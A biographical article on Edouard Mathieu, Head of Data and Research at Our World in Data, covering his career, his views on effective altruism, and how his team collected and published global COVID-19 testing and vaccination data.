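# Edouard Mathieu: from COVID-19 data to AI charts at Our World in Data

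## Education, early work and the role at Our World in Data

Edouard Mathieu is a data scientist and the Head of Data and Research at Our World in Data (OWID), a free online publication of charts, data and articles on large global problems such as poverty, disease and climate change. He joined in 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and led the work on testing and vaccination figures that news organisations and international institutions around the world used. He has since taken charge of research as well as data, and helped build OWID's pages on artificial intelligence.

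Max Roser, a social historian and development economist, began working on OWID in 2011, at first with the inequality researcher Tony Atkinson, and later added a research team at the University of Oxford. Roser is a professor of practice at the university's Blavatnik School of Government and directs the Oxford Martin Programme on Global Development, where some of his OWID colleagues also hold research posts. The site's publisher is a registered charity, Global Change Data Lab, rather than the university. OWID was small when Mathieu arrived, with eight people at the start of 2020. Wikipedia's *Our World in Data* gives six staff members at the start of the pandemic and 20 by late 2021.

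### From political science to data

On his personal website, Mathieu lists a bachelor's degree in social and political sciences, economics and humanities from Sciences Po Paris (2008–2011) and a master's in marketing and market research from the same university (2011–2013). In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Edouard Mathieu on Our World in Data* (2022), he said he arrived at 17 wanting to be an international reporter, but became less keen as he learned how precarious the work was. By the end of his bachelor's, he had found that he preferred technical subjects. He stayed at Sciences Po anyway, which he put down to "maybe just path dependency", and chose the available degree that looked closest to computer science, which was marketing with some digital specialisation. He finished it disappointed and without the computing skills he had hoped for.

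His first jobs were in communications. He managed social media for Europe Ecology–The Greens, the French Green party, in 2011–2012, while still a student, and then worked until 2015 as a social media analyst at the agency La Netscouade. He noticed that the part of that job he enjoyed was making the spreadsheet reports that clients occasionally wanted. Around 2014 he began learning data science from scratch, spending his evenings and weekends on dozens of courses that universities then offered for free on sites such as Coursera and edX.

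Employers did not take such courses very seriously. When he moved to Oxford and applied for a public health data job at the university, he reached the technical test partly by "highlighting some things more than others" on his CV and partly, he says, because his interviewers were open-minded. He now advises applicants to publish a few small analyses on questions they care about instead, so that employers can see both their skill and their drive.

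Mathieu worked at Oxford from 2015 to 2018, in the departments of Population Health and Primary Care Health Sciences, and was then lead data scientist at the consultancy Neoxia until 2020. From 2019 he also mentored data science students at OpenClassrooms, an online course provider. He keeps an archive of tutorials he wrote in these years for R, a programming language for statistics. They cover storing files efficiently, connecting R to databases, ranking the 32 teams of the 2018 football World Cup, and web scraping (using a script to extract information from web pages). The scraping tutorial dates from March 2018, and two years later he needed the technique every morning because many governments published their COVID-19 figures only on web pages.

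### Two papers on health records

Two papers from his Oxford years came out in 2019, after he had left for Neoxia.

In *Factors associated with potentially serious incidental findings and with serious final diagnoses*, Gibson, Nolan and colleagues (2019) studied the first 7,334 people scanned by UK Biobank, up to December 2015. UK Biobank is a research project that follows half a million British adults and set out to scan 100,000 of them. A research scan sometimes shows a possible tumour or aneurysm that nobody was looking for, which doctors call an incidental finding. Telling a participant about a potentially serious one nearly always leads to further appointments and tests. The team compared two ways of checking the scans. Radiologists reviewed every image from the first 1,000 people, while for the other 6,334, radiographers, who carry out the scans, passed on only the images that worried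 them.

The radiologists found something potentially serious in 179 of their 1,000 people (17.9%), against 104 of 6,334 (1.6%) under the lighter method, in which radiographers flagged scans. After up to six months of follow-up with the participants and their doctors, 54 of the 283 people with a finding, about one in five, turned out to have a serious disease. Roughly a third of the findings from the lighter method were serious, against an eighth from full review. But the lighter method led to only about a quarter as many serious diagnoses per person scanned (0.5% against 2.1%). Among the participants' characteristics, only age was clearly linked to the risk. Mathieu was the fourth of 13 authors. Gibson and Nolan published the statistical code under their own names, which suggests that they did the modelling and that Mathieu contributed in another way.

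His part in the other paper is clearer. Lay-Flurrie, Mathieu and colleagues (2019), in *Patient consultation rate and clinical and NHS outcomes*, asked whether patients fare better at general practices that see them more often. Lay-Flurrie and Mathieu conducted the analyses, according to the statement of contributions, and Lay-Flurrie wrote the draft. They used a year of anonymised records, from April 2013 to March 2014, covering some 2.7 million patients at 283 English practices. (The title says 238, which looks like two swapped digits.)

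Much of the work was preparing the data. The team grouped the records' 51 codes for type of contact and 67 codes for staff role into a few categories. They then linked the records to death registrations, hospital admissions, deprivation scores, staffing figures, a national patient survey and practices' scores under a pay-for-performance scheme for chronic disease care. After that, they ran regression models that adjusted for the age, sex and deprivation of each practice's patients and for its staffing.

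The main result was no detectable link between doctor consultations and death rates. One more consultation per patient per year was associated with a death rate 1.01 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.04). Hospital admissions showed the same pattern, and so did consultations with nurses. However, an extra nurse consultation per patient per year was associated with 91% higher odds of a better quality score, and practices with more doctor consultations did better on some of the survey's questions about access.

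These results don't show what more appointments would do for a particular patient, because they compare whole practices at a single point in time. Practices with more doctors per 1,000 patients unexpectedly had higher mortality, which shows the danger of inferring such effects from this comparison. Lay-Flurrie and colleagues suggest that practices may hire more doctors where people are sicker, though they do not rule out chance.

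Both papers use standard statistical methods. The general practice study mainly required patience with other people's records: reconciling inconsistent codes, joining sources that weren't designed to fit together, turning counts into rates per person, and stating what was missing. Mathieu's later work required much the same. The Biobank study showed how far the number of findings depends on how hard someone looks. COVID-19 case counts had the same weakness in 2020. As Mathieu told Hear This Idea, they made little sense without knowing how much testing a country was doing.

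### Effective altruism

By the time these papers appeared, Mathieu also had public ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. In 2018 he pledged, through the organisation Giving What We Can, to donate 10% of his income for life to highly effective charities. That September he interviewed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre at Cambridge, about threats to humanity's survival for Five Books, a website on which experts recommend five books about their subject. This interview alone is weak evidence of a particular interest in the topic, as he lists seven for the site, and the others range from programming to modern Japanese literature and a conversation with the economist Thomas Piketty.

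Mathieu gave his fullest statement on the movement five years later in *AMA*, a written question session on the Effective Altruism Forum (Mathieu, 2023). He compared effective altruism with the Green and environmental circles he had known before, where he remembered motivated reasoning and cherry-picked evidence. He added that the people there were not necessarily wrong, but that the way they made up their minds seemed badly flawed in retrospect. He thought effective altruists were much better at forming their views and saw this as their main advantage.

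Mathieu thought effective altruists often failed to understand, as the Greens did, that it matters how others see you. He had met quite a few people in the movement who thought its public image was irrelevant as long as they said smart things backed by evidence. "I believe this is deeply wrong", he wrote, because nobody will bring a community with a terrible image into public debate, however right it is. He had seen the same attitude in a minority who treated politeness as something that slowed clever people down.

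Mathieu also thought the effective altruism movement was careless about its institutions. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, had collapsed in late 2022, and people were asking who should sit on the boards of effective altruist organisations and how far those boards should overlap. Mathieu wrote that many dismissed these questions as boring, and that many were equally relaxed about charities with less than a year's money in the bank. One reader objected that short funding is a useful filter, because a charity that can prove its worth will always raise more and a poor one will close. Mathieu replied that charities do not behave like firms in a model of perfect competition, since ineffective ones survive for decades while promising ones struggle. He added that a charity that wants experienced staff has to hire people with mortgages and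 children, for whom the difference between "less than a year" and "2-3 years" of funding matters a great deal.

The comparison with the Greens is based on an old impression. The only Green job on Mathieu's CV lasted about a year, more than a decade before he wrote. The argument about funding is stronger because it depends on how people choose jobs, and he was by then hiring for a growing team.

He had made a related point on Hear This Idea the year before, arguing that effective altruist organisations should publish the code behind their analyses by default and hold back only what is sensitive, such as some work on biosecurity. He conceded that far more people can read a spreadsheet than a script. He also admitted that he had never worked at one of these organisations, and that some of their staff had told him he overestimated how much code they had.

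A forum user asked Mathieu about a grant from Longview, a funder close to the effective altruism movement, because OWID had later run an article on longtermism, the idea that the interests of future generations deserve great weight. He answered that the 2020 grant came without conditions and paid for product development across the site, that the article appeared about two years later, and that funders never review content. He saw a link only in the loose sense that both organisations care about humanity's long-term future. By his account, the movement does influence how the team ranks problems. OWID's principles broadly follow the movement's test of importance, tractability and neglectedness, except that "tractable" at OWID means that good enough data exist.

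### The job and the colleagues

When the pandemic began, Mathieu was a consultant who wanted to do something more useful. He contacted Roser and offered to help, and Roser put him to work on testing data. For a few months he did both jobs. He told Hear This Idea that it felt like a big risk because he knew nothing about the subject, though he also knew he could always go back to consulting.

Mathieu's first title at Our World in Data was Head of Data. An older copy of its team page describes the post as overseeing the whole process of data collection, transformation and documentation. Before COVID-19 there had been no data team, only developers who built the website and researchers who wrote the articles. By his account, the new team spent its days importing and cleaning files, making country names consistent, checking units, dividing by population and producing charts. He ran no machine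 learning models, and he warned applicants who hoped to that they would be disappointed. He looked for good judgement, which he found rare. For example, if two series on carbon emissions had to be joined but did not match for several years, a good candidate would read how each source produced its numbers rather than delete those years.

Mathieu became Head of Data and Research in 2023. According to his staff profile, Our World in Data's *Edouard Mathieu*, he manages the researchers, writers and data scientists who produce the articles and charts. When a forum user asked in 2023 which of OWID's work had mattered most, Mathieu put the COVID-19 data first by a wide margin, followed by Hannah Ritchie's articles on food and energy and Roser's essays. He still writes some pieces himself. One from April 2023 explains age standardisation, a method for comparing disease rates between a young population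 and an old one, and another, from October 2025, examines whether the news reflects what people die from.

Eight colleagues come up repeatedly in his work. Six of them, all except Saloni Dattani and Veronika Samborska, co-wrote the paper on the vaccination dataset with him (Mathieu, Ritchie and colleagues, 2021). Of the eight, only Dattani had left Our World in Data by January 2026, according to its team page that month.

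| Colleague | Role as of January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Max Roser | Founder, editor and executive co-director |
| Esteban Ortiz-Ospina | Executive co-director; an economist |
| Hannah Ritchie | Deputy editor and science outreach lead; formerly head of research, with a focus on the environment |
| Joe Hasell | Head of product and design; also researches poverty and inequality |
| Charlie Giattino | Communications and outreach manager; joined as a researcher in 2020 |
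| Lucas Rodés-Guirao | Senior data scientist, working on datasets and data infrastructure since 2021 |
| Veronika Samborska | Member of the data and research team since 2023; a computational neuroscientist who had worked in data journalism at the *Financial Times* |
| Saloni Dattani | Former researcher and project lead on health, 2021–2025 |

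## How the COVID-19 testing and vaccination data were collected

Most of the COVID-19 figures on Our World in Data came from other organisations. The team cleaned them, added its own calculations and republished them with credit. *How our team at Our World in Data became a global data source* (Mathieu, Dattani and Rodés-Guirao, 2024) names testing and vaccination as two prominent exceptions. The team built these datasets itself from each country's own sources, and Mathieu did most of his pandemic work on them.

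### What the team republished

OWID always took its counts of confirmed cases and deaths from other organizations, and it changed sources several times. In early March 2020, Ritchie and Roser spent their mornings copying numbers by hand from World Health Organization (WHO) reports, which often contained obvious errors, such as global totals that did not match the sum of the countries. The team switched to the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), an EU agency, on 19 March, and to Johns Hopkins University in the United States on 30 November. Ritchie (2020) explained in *Our World in Data switches to Johns Hopkins University* that OWID made the second switch because the ECDC was about to start publishing weekly and OWID wanted to keep its daily updates.

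Mathieu told Hear This Idea that when the team republished ECDC data, it emailed the ECDC almost every day about mistakes. A typical mistake, he said, was an extra zero at the end of a number. The team also calculated averages, rates per person and the ratio of deaths to cases, which the raw files lacked.

Our World in Data's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and data, lists who produced each data series. The table shows the arrangement after March 2023.

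| Series | Who produced it | Countries and territories |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinations | OWID, from official sources | 218 |
| Tests and positive rate | OWID, from official sources | 193 |
| Hospital and intensive care patients | OWID, partly from existing collections such as the ECDC's | 46 |
| Confirmed cases and deaths | WHO (previously Johns Hopkins) | 219 |
| Reproduction rate (how many people each infected person infects) | Four outside researchers, using a statistical model | 196 |
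| Policy responses, such as school closures | A University of Oxford project | 185 |

### Testing

Joe Hasell and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina started the testing dataset in March 2020. Mathieu joined that month to manage it, with help especially from Cameron Appel and Daniel Gavrilov. The first country series went online on 3 April.

The dataset was needed because case counts depend on how much a country tests. Suppose two countries each report 1,000 cases in a week, but one carried out 5,000 tests and the other 100,000. The positive rate (the share of tests that come back positive) is 20% in the first country and 1% in the second. The case counts make the two outbreaks look the same, but the first country is probably testing mainly people who are already ill and missing many infections.

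The positive rate is only a rough guide to how many infections a country is detecting. *A cross-country database of COVID-19 testing* (Hasell, Mathieu and colleagues, 2020) cites a modelling study in which outside researchers estimated the share of infections that countries were detecting and compared it with the number of tests per case, the inverse of the positive rate. The correlation was weak (0.16, where 1 is perfect), although there was a positive relationship between 10 and 35 tests per case.

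The journal *Scientific Data* published this paper in October 2020. Hasell was the first of its eight authors and Mathieu the second. By 31 August the database covered 94 countries, home to 69% of the world's population. The team later extended it to more than 130 countries and territories according to its own history, or 193 according to the count on GitHub.

The hardest problem was that some governments reported how many people they had tested and others how many swabs. If 5,000 people take two swabs each and 1,000 of them turn out to be infected, a country that counts people reports a positive rate of 20%, while one that counts swabs reports 10%. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how often people were retested, which governments rarely published.

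The Our World in Data team labelled each testing series "people tested", "tests performed" or "samples tested", or marked the unit as unclear, and kept different units in separate series. It also described what each country's number included. This let a careful reader see which comparisons were safe, though it did not make the countries comparable.

The team wanted to count only PCR tests, which detect the virus's genetic material, because countries generally used these to confirm cases. It excluded figures for testing capacity, for test kits sent out but not yet used, and for single regions or cities. Each figure had to include both positive and negative results and cover a known period.

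Governments also revised their figures. Where a source published only a running total, the team calculated daily tests by subtracting the previous day's total from each new one, so any correction appeared in the figure for the day the government made it. Poland took 236,927 samples off its total on 8 August 2020, and Japan added 48,382 people on 18 June. OWID left such jumps in the data because it aimed to copy the official record accurately. It did this even when the result was an impossible negative number of daily tests, since smoothing the figure without saying so would have hidden the correction.

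For some countries, the team relied on volunteers or other groups who had already gathered the official numbers. Every day it picked three of these numbers at random and checked them by hand against the government's publication, so it checked each outside source about once a week. When it found a discrepancy, it dropped that source for the country's entire series.

### Vaccination

By late 2020 vaccines were close, and the team asked international health institutions whether any planned to count vaccinations globally. None did. According to Mathieu, Dattani and Rodés-Guirao, Mathieu persuaded his colleagues to build a global count, arguing that their processes were good enough by then.

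The United Kingdom gave its first vaccination outside a trial on 8 December and published its first count on 13 December. OWID began collecting vaccination data three days later. *Our World in Data is now tracking Coronavirus (COVID-19) vaccinations* (Mathieu, Ritchie and Roser, 2021) announced the dataset on 8 January.

Mathieu, Ritchie and colleagues described the vaccination dataset in *A global database of COVID-19 vaccinations*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in May 2021. According to the paper, Mathieu led the study and collected the data, with input from Appel, Charlie Giattino and Lucas Rodés-Guirao. Ritchie wrote the manuscript, Ortiz-Ospina and Hasell did background research and editing, and Roser managed the project.

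The dataset had nine variables, built from three basic counts:

- **Doses given:** the total, the total per 100 people, the daily number, its seven-day average, and that average per million people.
- **People with at least one dose:** the number and the share of the population.
- **Fully vaccinated people:** the number and the share of the population, where "fully" means every dose that the vaccine's original schedule required.

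When someone receives the first dose of a two-dose vaccine, the number of doses and the number of people with at least one dose each go up by one. The second dose adds one to the number of doses and to the number of fully vaccinated people, but doesn't change the number of people with at least one dose.

On 7 April 2021 the dataset covered 169 countries and 710 million doses, and about 5% of the world's population had received at least one dose. Separate counts of people with at least one dose and people with both showed differences in governments' strategies that a chart of total doses would have hidden. Britain had delayed second doses to reach more people with a first, so 46.7% of its population had at least one dose but only 8.4% had both. In Israel the figures were 61.2% and 56.5%.

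The team acknowledged in the paper that it had checked whether it copied official figures correctly but had not audited the figures themselves. It did not count doses that governments had ordered or received, and it did not try to measure how well the vaccines worked. Some governments reported late, and others gave only a total, without separating first and second doses. The team also foresaw that boosters would distort the existing counts and proposed a separate variable for them, which it added that August.

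Coverage later reached 210 countries and territories in the team's own account, slightly below the 218 on GitHub.

### From a minister's tweet to a chart

Each day, the team first had to find each country's numbers. Mathieu told Hear This Idea that a few days into France's vaccination campaign, the health minister tweeted that the country had vaccinated 2,000 people. There was no file or press release, so the team entered the figure by hand and cited the tweet. Several countries announced their totals only in press conferences, so somebody at OWID had to watch the videos. Some health ministries in poorer countries published on Facebook, and Mathieu guessed they did so because their own websites would have crashed too often. Sometimes a prime minister and a health minister gave slightly different numbers, and it was unclear who was right.

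The team then had to copy the figures, and Mathieu said they "spent a lot of time doing awful things". Malawi published its figures inside an image, and having someone read it and type in the number every day took less work than setting up image recognition. When the text was in a language nobody on the team could read, Mathieu checked that he had the right figure by pointing his phone at the computer screen and letting Google Translate scan it.

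Other countries were easier to automate. At best, a government kept a plain data file at a fixed address, and a short script downloaded it. At worst, it had only a dashboard, so the script had to open a simulated browser, wait for the page to load and read the number from a particular place on the screen. If a ministry developer moved that number to the left, the script failed. The team ran the collection every morning and spent a couple of hours fixing it for the several countries where it had crashed.

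The team's software then checked the data for negative values, dates out of order and sudden changes in a country's rate. A person also verified every automated source when the team first added it. To guard against late reports, the software held back the newest daily testing figure if it was less than half the previous one, until another day's data arrived.

After that the team harmonised country names and definitions. For example, some governments counted people as fully vaccinated after one dose if they had already had COVID-19. OWID ignored this rule and counted only doses, as it explains in *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Vaccinations*, its page of charts and answers to readers' questions. This made countries easier to compare, but OWID's figures differed from some official totals.

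Dividing by population caused more disagreements. Suppose a country of 10 million people, including 7.5 million adults, has vaccinated 6 million adults. Its government might announce that it has reached 80% of adults, while OWID would show 60% because it always divided by the whole population. Eligibility rules varied between countries and kept changing, so shares of the eligible population would not have been comparable. The population figures came mostly from the United Nations. Where these were too low, or where a territory had vaccinated many tourists and foreign workers, the result could exceed 100%.

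Finally, the team calculated the seven-day average, the mean of a day's figure and the six before it. This removes the dips that appear when offices close at weekends. For countries that did not report daily, the team first filled the gaps. If a government announced a total of 50,000 doses one Monday and 64,000 the next, OWID assumed 2,000 doses a day in between. This gives the correct daily average for the week but doesn't show which days were busy. In the testing data, the team filled gaps of up to 21 days this way.

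OWID published the data files and code on GitHub, where anyone could download them or trace a number to its source. Most readers used the charts instead, especially the COVID-19 Data Explorer, which OWID launched on 15 May 2020. It let people choose countries, switch between measures and adjust for population without downloading anything. OWID's charting tool could not handle daily data when the pandemic began, so two OWID software engineers, Breck Yunits and Gavrilov, rebuilt it.

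By October 2022, Mathieu said, nearly all of this routine ran automatically, because many governments had started publishing proper files and the WHO was passing on figures from poorer countries.

### Counting people who needed only one dose

Most COVID-19 vaccines required two doses, but a few, including Johnson & Johnson's, required only one. Several EU countries used both kinds, which created a definitional problem that took weeks to resolve.

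Suppose a country has given 700,000 first doses and 300,000 second doses, and 100,000 of the first doses were of a one-dose vaccine. The people who received that vaccine are fully vaccinated, as are those who received a second dose, so the total is 400,000. If the government does not report vaccine types, outsiders can count only the 300,000 people with second doses, a quarter fewer than the true number. The number of people with at least one dose is 700,000 either way.

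If a government publishes only the total number of doses, readers can't tell how many people have been vaccinated. A total of 1,000,000 doses could have gone to 500,000 people who received two each or to a million people who received one.

Some errors were already in the data that countries reported. In the United States, Mathieu said, records sometimes listed a person's second dose as another first dose, which inflates the number of people with at least one dose and lowers the number of fully vaccinated people. A few other governments answered his questions vaguely or not at all, which gave him the impression that they were presenting rough estimates as exact counts. He thought these figures were off by a few percentage points rather than invented, but he was guessing from correspondence, since OWID could not check national registers.

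The team had some bargaining power because for months it ran the only global count, and governments that had begun vaccinating wrote to ask for their country to be included. Mathieu and his colleagues could then ask them for a spreadsheet and the names of the vaccines. They also sent out a template for vaccination data (Herre, Rodés-Guirao and colleagues, 2024, *Best practices for government agencies to publish data*). A few governments brought the team into meetings about how to publish their data, but most did not, and the team worked with whatever they released.

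### Volunteers

The team was too small to follow some 200 countries alone. More than 700 people made over 7,000 contributions through GitHub, a total that includes comments and bug reports as well as data. Volunteers found official sources in places the team did not know, translated announcements, reported errors and proposed changes to the code. *Innovative platforms for data aggregation, linkage and analysis* (Blauer, Brownstein and colleagues, 2023), which Mathieu co-wrote, describes volunteers as particularly crucial in the first six months of the vaccination dataset. This is consistent with activity on GitHub, which peaked in early 2021.

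Rodés-Guirao was one of these volunteers. When Mathieu and colleagues posted a first version of the vaccination paper on 26 March 2021, he was not among its seven authors. OWID hired him in April to improve its processes on GitHub. He is the eighth author of the final manuscript, but its acknowledgements still list him among the outside helpers. By the end of the year he was running all the coronavirus data pipelines and updates, so Mathieu no longer did most of the daily work he had started.

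### The end of the testing series and a new source for cases

OWID stopped adding to the testing dataset on 23 June 2022 but kept the historical data online. Mathieu, Appel and Rodés-Guirao explained why in *Ending our COVID-19 testing data updates*. Many people were now testing themselves at home, and it was increasingly unclear which kinds of test the official numbers included. Countries also differed more and more on who could get a free laboratory test and what counted as a confirmed case. The problem with units, present since 2020, had become too large to solve with labels. After the highly infectious Omicron variant appeared, health authorities paid more attention to hospital admissions and deaths, and reported tests less often.

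The team collected vaccination data for longer than testing data. It cut its updates to weekdays in March 2022 and kept developing the COVID-19 data on GitHub until the summer of 2024. The vaccination charts now combine the team's historical figures with data that the WHO updates quarterly, according to Our World in Data's *Future updates of our data on COVID-19*.

OWID had to change its source for cases and deaths again when Johns Hopkins announced that it would stop updating its count on 10 March 2023. Mathieu and Rodés-Guirao (2023), in *Our World in Data will rely on data from the WHO*, said that the team would replace the entire series on 8 March, rather than add WHO figures to the end of the old one, so that the numbers would stay consistent over time. (The log on GitHub dates the change to 10 March.) Chart addresses and variable names stayed the same, and the team kept a copy of the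 Johns Hopkins version available. The WHO updated its figures weekly. OWID had left the ECDC in 2020 over weekly updates, but by 2023 it considered the WHO's weekly data the best way to continue the series.

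## How the COVID-19 data were used, and what Mathieu concluded

### Who used the data

Many people saw OWID's COVID-19 figures without visiting its site. Mathieu told Hear This Idea that the vaccination data fed the dashboards of *The Guardian*, the BBC, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, which presented the data in their own designs. The WHO used the data too. When Johns Hopkins began its own vaccination count, it continually compared its numbers with OWID's, according to Blauer and colleagues. Herre and colleagues say people viewed the COVID-19 data billions of times.

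Donald Trump and Joe Biden also used charts of OWID data. Mathieu and colleagues reproduce a press photograph from May 2020 of Trump holding one up in the Oval Office, and an animated chart based on OWID data that Biden, then a candidate, tweeted that July. Both uses predate the vaccination dataset, and neither is evidence that a chart changed a decision.

Mathieu said that researchers had cited the data in "hundreds of papers" by October 2022. That was his own rough figure, and it covers everything in OWID's COVID-19 files, including numbers that other organisations had collected. For example, *Measuring influencing factors affecting mortality rates during the COVID-19 pandemic* used OWID data on 156 countries and territories, but the case and death counts in those data came from Johns Hopkins.

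Mathieu was cautious about how much any of this influenced governments. In his 2023 question session, he wrote that much of it happens in private, and that the team sometimes learned of it only by chance, as when a friend in government texted a colleague to say that OWID's charts had come up in a critical meeting. He was more confident about public debate. He was pleased to see two people arguing fiercely about COVID-19 on Twitter and both citing OWID, because in most political arguments each side rejects the other's sources. A few readers emailed after their booster shots to ask the team to add them to the count, though he never worked out whether they were joking.

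### France and Hungary

When Hear This Idea asked which decisions the data had informed, Mathieu said that people mainly used them to compare countries. He was surprised by how much this mattered. In France, where he lived, people judged almost every government decision against what Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain were doing.

His best example was the start of vaccination in the EU in late December 2020. As he remembered it, the French government published nothing for the first few days and then announced that it had vaccinated 80 people in four days, while Germany had vaccinated several thousand. People mocked the government, and he thought the comparison "obviously" pushed it to vaccinate faster.

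Press reports from the time support most of this. The Los Angeles Times (2021) reported that France had vaccinated 516 people in the first six days, while Germany had vaccinated more than 200,000 in the first week. On 5 January the health minister, Olivier Véran, promised to catch up with France's neighbours within days, according to Medical Xpress' *France vows faster vaccine rollout after criticism* (2021). A day later, Michigan Public's *After Slow Start, Europeans Call For Quicker Vaccines Against COVID-19* (2021) cited an OWID chart on which France came last in doses per person, behind Mexico and Argentina. France was already vaccinating faster by then, giving 5,000 doses on 5 January and 12,500 on 6 January, according to health ministry figures in The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France.

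So there is good independent evidence that comparisons embarrassed the French government and that OWID's chart was part of the coverage. OWID's own contribution is much harder to determine. Quartz took the figure of 516 from another website, CovidTracker, and compared it with Britain's total without citing OWID's chart. A campaign that began with a few dozen injections a day would also have sped up somewhat without mockery.

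In a more direct but less certain case, Mathieu said that Hungary allowed a vaccine once the world had used a million doses of it, and that officials relied on OWID's data to check. He found this "pretty crazy as a way to evaluate a vaccine", though he could see some sense in it.

The rule existed, but it was stricter than he remembered. A decree of 28 January 2021 required that at least three countries, including one EU member or candidate, had approved the vaccine, and that at least a million people had received it, rather than a million doses being given. Portfolio's *Hungary to approve Sinopharm vaccine using legal shortcut* (2021) reported that the foreign minister would judge whether a vaccine had reached a million people. If a vaccine met the conditions, the Hungarian regulator had to authorise it without further investigation, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Hungarian government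 legislative act opens the door to Chinese vaccines*.

Mathieu is the only source for the claim that Hungary used OWID's numbers. It may well be true, since OWID had the only global count at the time. But the decree seemed designed for the Chinese Sinopharm vaccine, and Portfolio noted that far more than a million people in China had already received it, so nobody needed a precise count for that vaccine, at least.

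### Death rates by vaccination status

By late 2021, most adults in many countries had been vaccinated, and newspapers began to report that many of the people dying of COVID-19 had been too. Mathieu and Roser explained why these reports were misleading in *How do death rates from COVID-19 differ between people who are vaccinated*, which Our World in Data published in November 2021.

They asked readers to imagine a place with 60 people, of whom 50 are vaccinated and 10 are not. Five people die in each group. A newspaper could truthfully report that half of the dead were vaccinated, but the death rate is 10% among vaccinated people and 50% among the unvaccinated. Comparing only the deaths ignores the sizes of the two groups, a mistake statisticians call the base rate fallacy. The raw count becomes more misleading as a country vaccinates more people, and if everyone were vaccinated, all deaths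 would be among vaccinated people.

Real death rates from COVID-19 were far lower, so statisticians usually give them per 100,000 people. Suppose 30 of 600,000 vaccinated people die in a week, and 20 of 100,000 unvaccinated people die. More vaccinated people die, but their death rate is 5 per 100,000, compared with 20 per 100,000 for the unvaccinated.

Even these rates can mislead, because older people are more likely to die of COVID-19 and more likely to be vaccinated. In the invented example below, the vaccine cuts the death rate to a tenth at every age, yet the overall rate is higher among vaccinated people.

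| Deaths per 100,000 people | Unvaccinated | Vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 10 | 1 |
| Older people | 500 | 50 |
| Overall, if 2% of the unvaccinated and 50% of the vaccinated are older | 19.8 | 25.5 |
| Age-standardised, with 20% older people in both groups | 108 | 10.8 |

Age standardisation solves this by applying each group's death rates to the same mix of ages. In the last row, older people make up 20% of both groups, and the tenfold difference reappears.

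OWID did this calculation itself for Switzerland and Chile. For the United States, it used rates that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had already standardised. On 26 December 2021, Roser posted that the Swiss death rate was 20 times higher among unvaccinated people (reproduced in Links Medicus, 2022). Standardising by age doesn't remove other differences between the groups, such as previous infections or general health, so this ratio doesn't exactly measure how well the vaccines worked. But it is far better evidence than a count of deaths, and the fact-checkers at Science Feedback used OWID's rates to make the same point.

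The article became one of the most viewed on the site. It also tested Mathieu's belief that people on both sides of an argument trusted OWID. He thought they had done so in debates over lockdowns and other restrictions, but when the team published death rates by vaccination status, some readers said the figures could not be true and that people who wanted everyone vaccinated must be controlling or financing OWID.

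### Criticism of the WHO and governments

The pandemic lowered Mathieu's opinion of large international institutions. He still thought the world needed them, but he told Hear This Idea that if an epidemic started the next month, he would not expect much from the WHO. He said it had been "late to the party every time" on data. By his account, it published no vaccination figures for a good six months, which left OWID, a small charity, as the world's only source. He said the WHO then took about six more months to add a column for booster shots, by which time more than 100 countries were giving them. OWID had added its own in August 2021. Mathieu guessed that the WHO depended on a subcontractor for such changes, but admitted he did not know the full story.

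His most specific complaint was about the form the WHO sends to countries when a new disease appears. It has four pages per patient and asks for details such as age, sex and symptoms. This is useful at the start of an outbreak, when scientists need to know whom a disease affects and how. It also works for outbreaks on the scale of Ebola. But a country with 100,000 new cases a day would have to complete 400,000 pages daily, and countries stopped filling in the forms.

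Mathieu wanted the WHO to keep the form for detailed research and build a second system for totals, in which each government would have a key and send a single number each day. He doubted this would happen soon. When monkeypox (now called mpox) spread in 2022, he heard officials spend several weeks discussing which questions to put on the form. Meanwhile Global.health, a project based at Oxford, counted the cases, and OWID used its data rather than the WHO's.

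Mathieu criticized governments for building dashboards before publishing the data behind them. Health ministries spent weeks or months on dashboards, and many never published the underlying data file. He thought the reason was obvious from inside a ministry, because an adviser can show a minister a handsome dashboard, while a spreadsheet looks like unfinished work. He praised the British dashboard but thought it wasteful for 200 countries to build their own. He acknowledged that OWID may have made matters slightly worse, because governments knew it would collect their numbers however badly they published them.

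Some delays had more mundane causes. France had never needed to count anything like this so quickly. Mathieu had seen spreadsheets from the first weeks of vaccination there, when local health services sent their figures to a national authority and someone there added them together.

He made similar allowances for the WHO, which he said lacked money and technical staff but did its work fairly well once it got going. He also found its officials willing to improve. He said less about its legal limits. The WHO has no independent authority to collect data and depends on what its member countries send, as The Wire, an Indian news site, points out. Mathieu believed it had real power to impose formats. The case form is some evidence for this, but countries abandoned it without apparent penalty.

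The WHO does not seem to have answered him directly, but two of its officials, Morgan and Pebody (2022), had already conceded part of his argument five months before the interview. *The WHO Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence* lists fragmented data, incompatible information systems and a lack of standard methods among the problems that COVID-19 had exposed.

Mathieu thought even his own team at OWID would be of little help in the first days of a much deadlier pandemic. The team worked faster than the WHO but still needed days or weeks, and its work was useful in 2020 partly because there were already enough cases for averages and totals to be meaningful.

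### Worldometer's reply

Mathieu and colleagues were more critical of sites such as Worldometer, a statistics website with a very large audience in 2020, writing that they "lacked transparency about their sources or contradicted official figures".

Worldometer rejects the first charge. In its account of the pandemic, it says that it linked directly to the source of every update and was therefore more transparent than its rivals. It also explains why its numbers sometimes differed from official ones. On 26 March 2020, for instance, the Italian authorities entered 449 deaths for Piedmont instead of 499. Worldometer says it confirmed the mistake with officials in the region and corrected its total. When governments announced a backlog of old cases, it spread them over the days they belonged to.

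Worldometer's account is openly promotional, but it makes the second charge look weaker. Official figures were sometimes wrong, and OWID copied them even then, whereas Worldometer tried to publish the best estimate. That estimate could be more accurate, but readers had to trust Worldometer's judgement.

### Proposals for better data

Mathieu published his proposals in three places. He was the sole author of only the first, a 2022 column in *Nature* entitled "Commit to transparent COVID data until the WHO declares the pandemic is over". He explained how governments and international organisations could better format and publish their data. *Nature* discussed the column on its podcast amid fears that countries lifting their restrictions would also stop reporting. Many did cut back their reporting, and OWID ended its testing series in June 2022.

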